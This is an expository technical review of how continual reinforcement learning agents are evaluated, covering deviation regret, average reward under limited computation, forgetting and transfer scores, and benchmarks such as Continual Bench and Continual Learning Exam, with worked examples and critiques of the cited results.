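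These players start the same game again in every round. Elelimy, Szepesvari and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, adapt the idea to an agent whose history never repeats. (Bowling and Elelimy (2025) had outlined it in a shorter paper with the same title.) The agent has a learning rule $\sigma$ that picks a policy after each history, and a deviation $\phi$ turns each of these policies into another one. The deviation regret over $T$ steps is

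$$\rho_T(\phi)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=t}^{t+H-1}\gamma^{i-t}R_i\,\middle|\,\phi(\sigma),h_{t-1}\right]}_{\text{deviation return}}-\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=t}^{t+H-1}\gamma^{i-t}R_i\,\middle|\,\sigma,h_{t-1}\right]}_{\text{agent return}}\right).$$

Here $h_{t-1}$ is the agent's actual history before step $t$, $R_i$ is the reward at step $i$, $H$ is the number of steps to look ahead, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. For each step, we compare what the agent would earn over the next $H$ steps with and without the deviation, always starting from its actual history. The discounting restarts with each comparison, so late situations count as much as early ones.

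An agent passes if its regret falls to zero or below for every deviation in a chosen set. The set could contain every fixed policy the agent can represent. It could also contain deviations that change the action in one situation, or that shift all the weights of a neural network by the same amount. As with any comparator, a weak set makes the test easy to pass.

The game with actions A and B shows the effect of looking ahead. If $H$ is 1, deviation regret is the same as regret with the history kept, so the agent that always plays A has a regret of 0.5. If $H$ is 3 and there is no discounting, this agent would earn 1, 0 and 0.5 by switching to B for three steps. This is the same total as staying with A, so its regret is zero. The alternating agent earns nothing over three steps but would earn 0.75 on average by always playing A. Looking three steps ahead is enough here because the game depends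 on only the last two actions. If an action's effects take a thousand steps to appear, $H$ has to be at least that long.

*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* argues that holding the agent's history fixed leaves regret with no natural interpretation when the world reacts to the agent. Elelimy and colleagues reply that deviation regret can be clearly interpreted as how much the agent would have preferred to apply the deviation in the situations it actually faced. They point out that some reinforcement learning methods already evaluate one policy from situations that another policy reached.

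### Estimating the deviation return

An agent can estimate its deviation regret from its own record. It has already received the rewards in the agent return, and it can reweight the same rewards to estimate the deviation return. The weight for the $H$ steps from step $t$ is

$$W_t=\prod_{i=t}^{t+H-1}\frac{\text{probability of action }a_i\text{ under the deviation}}{\text{probability of action }a_i\text{ under the agent's policy}},$$

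where $a_i$ is the action that the agent took. If $G_t$ is the discounted reward it received over those steps, the estimated regret is the average of $W_tG_t-G_t$. (The algorithm printed in the paper subtracts in the opposite order, but the definition and the proofs use deviation return minus agent return.)

Suppose an agent picks one of two actions at random at each step, the deviation is to always take the first, and $H$ is 3. If the agent takes the first action three times in a row, the weight is 8, and otherwise it is 0. The weighted estimate is correct on average, but seven out of eight situations provide no information about what the deviation would have earned.

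Elelimy and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the true deviation regret if the agent always takes every action with at least some probability $c$ above zero. But a weight can be as large as $c^{-H}$. With a $c$ of 0.1 and a horizon $H$ of 10, that is ten billion, and their error bound is too loose to be useful until the agent has taken more than $10^{22}$ steps. Longer horizons make this far worse. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward must be 459 steps away before it counts for less than 1% of its full value. An agent choosing at random between two actions would match a fixed sequence of that length about once in $10^{138}$ attempts.

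Because of the minimum probability, the agent never stops tossing the worse coin, just like the rule that explores on one step in ten. Its regret for the deviation "always toss the better coin" therefore can't vanish. The agent can pass the regret test only if the policies in the deviation set have the same minimum probability.

### Staying in the worse state

Elelimy and colleagues illustrate the difference from policy regret with a two-state world. STAY earns 1 point in state 1 and 2 points in state 2. SWITCH moves the agent to the other state and always subtracts 10 points. The agent starts in state 2, and the discount factor is 1/2.

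An agent that always chooses STAY in state 2 has a discounted return of $2+1+\tfrac12+\dots=4$. But the agent doesn't know the rewards in advance. State 1 could be much better in another world, where an agent that never left state 2 would have persistent regret. So suppose the agent tries SWITCH once and reaches state 1. If it always chooses STAY from then on, its return from that point is $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\dots=2$. If it goes back to state 2 and stays there, its return is $-10+\tfrac12\times4=-8$.

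Policy regret compares the agent with one that never left state 2, so the agent has 1 point of regret per step while it stays in state 1. Deviation regret starts the comparison in state 1, from which no policy earns more than 2, so the agent has no regret at any later step. Elelimy and colleagues argue that it makes little sense to keep comparing the agent with one that never took the first SWITCH.

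This verdict depends on the discount factor. Going back is worthwhile if

$$-10+\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}>\frac{1}{1-\gamma},$$

which is true when $\gamma$ is above 11/12. With a $\gamma$ of 0.95, for example, the agent's return is 28 if it goes back and 20 if it stays. Without discounting, going back is better whenever $H$ is at least 13. So an agent with a long life gives up a lot by staying in state 1, and deviation regret reveals this only if the analyst looks far enough ahead.

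The agent can go back, but the world is not recoverable in the sense of *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* when $\gamma$ is 1/2. The best available return is 4 before the switch and 2 after it.

### Better policies from the agent's own past

To test the measure, Elelimy and colleagues used Swimmer, a simulated robot that learns to swim, and removed the resets that normally return it to a starting position. They used PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, to train ten agents that differed only in their random seeds for 50 million steps each. All ten improved for a while and then failed, and none was still learning successfully after about 20 million steps.

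A fall in average reward shows that an agent is doing worse, but not whether it could have done better in the same situation. The robot might have got stuck in a position from which no policy could swim. To test this, Elelimy and colleagues saved copies of each agent's network during training. Each of these checkpoints is a fixed policy that the agent's network can represent, so they are a suitable set of deviations. For each agent, the researchers selected the checkpoint with the best results and sampled its returns from various points in the agent's history. When the agent was failing, the checkpoint's return was almost always higher than the agent's, so the agent would have done better to stop learning and use an earlier version of itself.

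Selecting the best checkpoint afterwards can exaggerate the regret. Suppose 20 checkpoints are all as good as the agent, and the estimate for each has a standard error of 1 point. The one with the highest estimate will appear, on average, about 1.9 points better than the agent. Re-estimating its performance from new samples removes this bias. Noise is also unlikely to explain a checkpoint that does better than the agent from nearly every point after the failure.

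Even with new samples, the experimenters had the advantage of hindsight, because they knew how every checkpoint had performed, while the agent would have had to choose one before seeing the results. The experiment therefore shows that the network could represent a better policy and that this policy still worked from where the agent was, but not that a learning algorithm could have identified it in time. A fairer test would fix a rule in advance, such as returning to the checkpoint with the highest average reward so far, and apply it to new runs.

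### Comparing agents in different situations

Two agents in the same environment can end up in different situations, and deviation regret then compares each with a different benchmark. In an example from Elelimy and colleagues, an agent must first choose LEFT or RIGHT without knowing anything about either. LEFT leads to endless games of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who always plays rock, and RIGHT leads to endless games of Go against a strong but imperfect opponent.

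Suppose a win earns 1 point and anything else earns nothing. An agent that goes left and wins 95% of its games has a regret of 0.05 a game, because it could have won every game by playing paper. Another agent goes right and learns to win 60% of its games of Go, and no deviation in the set would win more. The second agent has less regret but earns less. Elelimy and colleagues accept that deviation regret can't rank all agents, and that benchmarks may still have to rank them by reward. But they argue that ranking by reward is also unsatisfactory here, because a mediocre learner that happens to go left will beat an excellent one that goes right.

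Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, recommend deviation regret for a similar reason. They argue that deployed agents should keep learning, and that average reward is a poor measure of them when a failure can be irreversible or a user can leave for good. An agent's long-run average then depends on which part of the world it ended up in.

But an agent can also end up in a bad place through its own fault. Suppose a sign correctly marks which of the two doors leads to 1 point a step and which leads to nothing, and the agent reads it and still takes the bad door. If $H$ is 100 and there is no discounting, the mistake adds 100 points of regret to the first comparison. In every later comparison, the agent is already behind the bad door, where no deviation would help. Its average deviation regret is 0.01 after 10,000 steps and 0.0001 after a million, although it keeps losing 1 point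 on every step. The long-run average therefore doesn't distinguish this agent from one that had no sign to read.

A recommendation system that drives away its only user would pass this test in the same way. When mistakes can be permanent, an analyst therefore also needs a measure that includes their lasting harm, such as total reward or, in a simulator that can replay the run, policy regret.

### Places where there is nothing to learn

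An agent might also lower its deviation regret by moving to a place where all policies earn the same. Suppose it is in a room where no action earns anything, and it would take 50 steps to reach a place outside that gives 1 point a step. If $H$ is 50, no deviation earns anything, so the agent has zero regret. If $H$ is 100, deviating by walking out earns 50 points, so the agent has a large regret for staying.

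Elelimy and colleagues therefore suggest increasing $H$ as the run goes on, though more slowly than time. This works only if the discount factor is high enough for distant rewards to matter. In the world with STAY and SWITCH, for example, a discount factor of 1/2 makes going back a bad choice however long $H$ is. The deviation set must also include a policy that leaves the room. Increasing $H$ also makes regret much harder to estimate. For an agent choosing at random between two actions, looking 100 steps ahead can produce weights of about $10^{30}$.

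If the agent can't get out of the situation it reached, it will have no regret for any value of $H$. Elelimy and colleagues reply that the agent is then doing the best it can in the world it found itself in. That is true, but an agent that can't learn at all would also have no regret there.

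## What do current tests of continual learners measure?

Some benchmarks for continual learners use a simpler "regret" than the measures discussed so far. They compare the agent with an imaginary one that succeeds every time. *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses this measure in Continual Bench, a simulation of a robot arm surrounded by six tasks. The agent learns to pick up and place an object, press a button, open a door, unplug a peg, close a window and turn off a tap, in that order.

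If $p(t)$ is the agent's success rate at time $t$ on the task it is currently learning, its regret up to time $w$ is

$$\text{Reg}(w)=\frac1w\int_0^w\bigl(1-p(t)\bigr)\,dt.$$

On a graph of success over time, this is the area between the agent's curve and a line at 100%, divided by the length of the run. Liu, Fu and their co-authors also report *average performance*, which at the end of the run is the agent's success rate averaged over all six tasks.

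They tested two kinds of agent. Model-based agents learn to predict how the world will respond to their actions and use the predictions to plan. Model-free agents learn directly which actions work. Within each kind, *fine-tuning* agents train only on the current task, *coreset* agents also keep a sample of old data, and *perfect memory* agents train on all data so far. Their own Online Agent is model-based, and its update formula takes all past data into account without storing them.

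| Agent | Regret | Average performance at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Online Agent | 27.6% | 72.9% |
| Perfect memory, model-based | 31.0% | 73.1% |
| Coreset, model-based | 30.8% | 61.8% |
| Fine-tuning, model-based | 37.7% | 24.9% |
| Perfect memory, model-free | 77.6% | 41.5% |
| Fine-tuning, model-free | 67.7% | 0.7% |

Each task comes up only once, so forgetting it afterwards doesn't increase regret. Coreset and perfect memory have almost the same regret in the model-based group, although perfect memory retains much more.

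Model-free fine-tuning has lower regret than the other agents in its group, which have between 77% and 79%. But by the end of the run it fails at almost every task, including the last one, which it had just been practising. Success on that task alone would have given it an average performance of 16.7%. Most of its successes must therefore have come earlier in the run. Regret averages over the whole run, so an agent that is losing its ability to learn can have the same regret as one that is improving.

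### Is perfect success attainable?

A regret of 27.6% is an average success rate of 72.4% subtracted from 100%. The subtraction doesn't change how the agents rank, and the result would equal an agent's room for improvement only if a 100% success rate were attainable.

Just after a switch, an agent usually lacks some of the knowledge it needs for the new task. The planning agents receive the new task's reward function and can still use what they know about the arm, but they may never have touched a tap before. Regret therefore depends on how often tasks change, and a regret figure means little without the schedule of tasks. Suppose an agent fails for the first 1,000 steps of every task and then always succeeds. Its regret is 10% if each task lasts 10,000 steps and 50% if each lasts 2,000, although it learns equally fast in both cases.

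Some of the shortfall may be unrelated to learning. At the end of the run, the Online Agent and model-based perfect memory still fail about 27% of the time, even though both have learned from all the data. This may be partly because the planner tries only a limited number of action sequences. A better comparator would use the same planner with the simulator's true dynamics. Regret against it would measure the loss from having to learn the dynamics, which an agent might be able to reduce to zero.

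Liu, Fu and their co-authors also prove a theorem about regret in the Online Agent's predictions, not its success at tasks. The difference between the agent's total prediction error and that of the best fixed set of weights grows no faster than $\sqrt{\log T}$. One of the assumptions, which they call mild, is very strong. After $t$ observations, a matrix computed from the features of any possible input must be within $1/t$ of the average over past inputs. The matrices of any two inputs can then differ by at most $2/t$. If this holds for every $t$, all inputs must have practically the same features, which is very unlikely to be true of an arm that moves from a button to a door. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the Online Agent's results.

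In *ProgAgent*, Tan, Adineera and Kim (2026) use the same kind of measure for an agent that learns from expert videos to estimate how far a task has progressed, and treats progress as reward. They report a regret of 26.2%, compared with 27.6% for the Online Agent. The 1.4-point difference is about the same size as the ±1.3-point margin they give for the Online Agent.

Tan and colleagues write that they used only three of the six Continual Bench tasks (the button, the door and the window). But the regret and average performance they report for all five agents from Continual Bench match the original six-task results after rounding. If ProgAgent faced three tasks and the others faced six, the figures don't show which is better. ProgAgent can also collect experience from thousands of simulations in parallel, and regret averaged over training time doesn't measure how much experience an agent needed.

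### Average reward with limited computation

Kumar and colleagues propose doing without a comparator. The aim is to maximise the long-run average reward,

$$\bar r_\pi=\liminf_{T\to\infty}\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}R_{t+1}\right],$$

subject to a limit on computation per step. (The limit inferior is the lowest level to which the average keeps returning, in case it never settles.) Nobody has to choose a learning target or work out what an informed agent would earn. Kumar and colleagues deliberately leave the kind of limit open, because the scarce resource could be arithmetic, memory or communication between processors.

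Many tests of continual learning measure how well an agent still does on old tasks. If the agent is judged by average reward, forgetting matters only if the lost information would have been useful again. For example, a program that detects card fraud can safely forget a type of fraud that new security measures have made impossible.

Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with images of handwritten digits. For each task, they scramble the pixels in a fixed way and reassign the labels, so an image of a 3 might have the label 5. The first scrambling returns in every second task, and the other scramblings each appear once. A task has 400 images, and the agent sees 16 per step, so it sees each image 80 times in a task of 2,000 steps. At each step, the agent makes one training update using those 16 images and 16 from its memory.

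One agent could store a million examples and another only 1,000. The second agent quickly forgot scramblings that never came back, but the two had similar average accuracy because most of what the second lost was information it would never need. Its memory holds a random sample of everything it has seen, so after 100 tasks, about 500 of its 1,000 examples come from the recurring task and only about 10 from each of the others.

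A third agent erased its network and its memory after every task. It did worse than the agent with the large memory when tasks lasted 2,000 steps, but only slightly worse when they lasted 20,000, because it then spent a much smaller share of its time relearning. Kumar and colleagues also tested smaller networks on tasks of 20,000 steps, reducing the two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 100, 25 and 10. As the network shrank, the agent that erased everything overtook the agent that never reset. At 10 units, the accuracy of the agent that never reset fell over time because its network became less able to learn. These results come from only three runs per setting.

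Another of their experiments uses a world with ten states and three actions, whose effects change at random times. The agent regularly raises its estimate of every action's value slightly, so that it eventually retries each one. The best increase was larger when the world changed faster, but the best step size was 0.2 at both rates of change. Kumar and colleagues scaled the rewards so that the best policy would earn 0.5 a step if the world stopped changing. This makes the results easier to interpret, but it also reintroduces a comparator, because 0.5 minus the agent's average reward is roughly its dynamic regret.

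In the last experiment, an agent predicts one of 100 binary signals. Nine of the others depend on the same hidden number and so can help, but the agent doesn't know which nine. An agent that learned which signals to use eventually did as well as one that knew from the start, and better than one that used only the signal it was predicting. But it needed roughly 100 times as much computation per step as the agent with one signal. The experiment therefore doesn't show which agent would do better under the objective that Kumar and colleagues propose, which sets an equal limit on computation.

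### What average reward leaves out

As with vanishing regret, no finite stretch affects the result, so an agent can waste its first 10,000 steps without lowering its long-run average. Kumar and colleagues expect this to matter little in practice. In a world that keeps changing, a slow learner loses reward after every change. For example, with the two coins that swap biases every 1,000 tosses, an agent that needs 50 tosses to notice the swap averages 0.785 points a toss, and one that needs 200 averages 0.74.

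They also argue that wasting 10,000 steps uses up some of an agent's finite memory. The agent has to keep track of where it is in that period, so it needs at least 10,000 different memory states, none of which it can use again afterwards. If more memory always improves performance, some agent could use those states better and earn more reward. The argument is sound, but the gain would be far too small to measure. Even a memory of 100 bits has about $10^{30}$ states, so losing 10,000 of them makes almost no difference.

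Average reward also doesn't measure how much better an agent could do. An accuracy of 60% might be close to the best possible with the available computation or far below it, and the only way to find out is to build a better agent.

When agents can't revisit situations, luck can decide the result. The definition averages over all possible runs, but researchers can carry out only a few. Suppose two identical agents choose at random between the two doors from earlier. With three runs each, there is a 69% chance that their average rewards will differ, however long the runs are. Deviation regret avoids this problem by starting each comparison from the situation the agent reached.

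### Forgetting and transfer

Other common scores measure forgetting and transfer separately. Continual World, a sequence of ten robot tasks that Maciej Wołczyk and co-authors published in 2021, has a standard version of each. *Forgetting* is the agent's success rate on a task just after training on it, minus its success rate on the same task at the end of the run. *Forward transfer* measures how much earlier tasks help with a new one. If $A$ is the agent's average success rate while training on a task, and $B$ is that of an agent learning the task from scratch, forward transfer is

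$$\frac{A-B}{1-B}.$$

Here $1-A$ and $1-B$ are the two agents' regrets against perfect success, so forward transfer is the fraction of the new agent's regret that earlier experience removes. For example, if $A$ is 70% and $B$ is 40%, regret falls from 60% to 30%, so forward transfer is 0.5. This score is easier to interpret than regret against perfect success, because its baseline is a real agent that also had to learn the task.

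Forgetting is hard to measure. Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* that success on old tasks can drop sharply just after a switch and then partly recover, so a test at the end of each task misses the drop. An agent may also fail an old task because it can't tell which objective now applies, even though it still has the skill.

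Liu, Fu and their co-authors describe a similar problem in Continual World. Every task uses the same part of the observation for the first object's position. When the arm pulls a door handle, the handle moves in an arc, but a drawer handle moves in a straight line. The agent can't predict both movements correctly unless it knows which task it is doing. An agent that gets worse at opening doors after learning about drawers may therefore lack information about the task, rather than the ability to remember.

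### Tuning over a whole lifetime

Researchers often use lifetime tuning, which means trying many settings for an agent, such as its step size, and reporting the one that did best over the whole run. Meinert and colleagues object that this can give the agent information it couldn't have if it had only one life. Regret also relies on privileged knowledge, but gives it to the comparator rather than the agent.

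Kumar and colleagues avoided this in the digit experiments by choosing settings on one sequence of tasks and testing them on other sequences with different scramblings. In the ten-state world, they chose the best settings for each environment and reported results for that same environment. Those results show what an agent can achieve if its designer already knows how fast the world will change.

In 2024, Golnaz Mesbahi and co-authors proposed tuning agents on only a small percentage of a run's data. The standard deep reinforcement learning agents they tested generally did poorly under this restriction, while several methods for keeping networks able to learn did surprisingly well. But early data can easily be misleading. Suppose two coins swap biases every 5,000 tosses in a run of 100,000, and the designer can use the first 1% for tuning. No swap happens in those 1,000 tosses, so an agent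 that never discards old evidence will look best, but it will then react slowly to every swap.

### Language-model agents that learn from experience

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests language-model agents on professional work. It has 120 tasks with five levels each, and an agent must pass each level to reach the next. The models' weights stay fixed, but agents can carry notes, procedures and other stored information from one task to the next. Another AI agent marks the work against criteria written by people. The best of 17 systems, Claude Code with the model Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the levels and completed all five levels in 23.3% of the tasks.

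The implied comparison is again with a perfect score, and the best system falls 52.3% short. But an agent that fails the first level of a task gets no credit for the other four, even if it could have passed them, so the shortfall may overstate how much of the work the system can't do.

The exam also compares agents that can submit their work only once with agents that get feedback after a failure and can try again. The second attempt raised the share of levels passed by a median of 5.3 percentage points. Such a gain needn't come from learning. An agent that learns nothing and has an even chance of passing on each attempt would pass 19% of the levels with one attempt per level and 46% with two, because each success also opens further levels.

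One could isolate the benefit of experience by comparing an agent that reaches a level after working through the earlier ones to a fresh copy that starts at that level. *Continual Learning Exam* allows this comparison because a run can start at any level with the necessary files supplied.

ARC-AGI-3, which Meinert and colleagues include in their review of benchmarks, uses human players as the comparator. Agents play unfamiliar games without being told the rules or the goal, and their score depends on how many actions they need compared with the human players. The humans also had to work out the rules, so the standard they set is attainable. But each game has separate levels and allows resets, so the test doesn't show how an agent would cope with one long life.

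Meinert and colleagues propose a game that comes closer to this. An agent wanders through an endless grid with no resets, eating beans that affect its levels of food and water. Both levels start at 100 and fall by 0.1 a step, so an agent that eats nothing reaches zero after 1,000 steps. Bitter beans reduce reward as soon as the agent eats them, but changes in food and water affect reward only when a level is below zero. The agent can therefore learn which beans restore each level before either runs low. The colours of the beans change from region to region, so it also has to keep learning. One measure is how quickly the agent finds the right bean when it first runs short, depending on which beans it has already tried. This isn't a controlled comparison, because an agent that tried more beans may just be better at exploring.

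The agent can also earn up to 1 point a step by following a moving band of light. Nobody yet knows how close an agent could get to that maximum while also finding food and water, and Meinert and colleagues leave testing agents to later work.

### Why a finite test can't prove endless learning

As Meinert and colleagues point out, any test covers only a finite part of a lifetime, so it can't prove that learning will continue forever. Two agents could learn equally well throughout a test of any length and get the same score, even if one then stopped learning for good and the other continued. This is especially a problem for long-run average reward, which depends entirely on what happens after the test.

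Checking whether an agent's parameters are still changing also isn't enough to tell whether it is learning. Meinert and colleagues note that an agent could learn a general method of adapting and then use it with fixed parameters, as long as new evidence still changes its memory and behaviour. And if an agent can already handle every variation in a test, a high score no longer shows that it is learning.

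Longer tests can still reveal failures that shorter ones miss. The simulated swimming robots, for example, improved at first but later failed. Researchers can look for such declines by introducing a new task at different points in a run and measuring how long the agent takes to learn it. Meinert and colleagues report that CLEAR, a method that replays old experience, learned a new task at a similar rate whether it came early or late. This is good evidence that CLEAR can keep learning up to the latest point tested. Predicting that an agent will keep learning after that point requires a further reason, such as the growing bonus that makes UCB1 return to a neglected coin.
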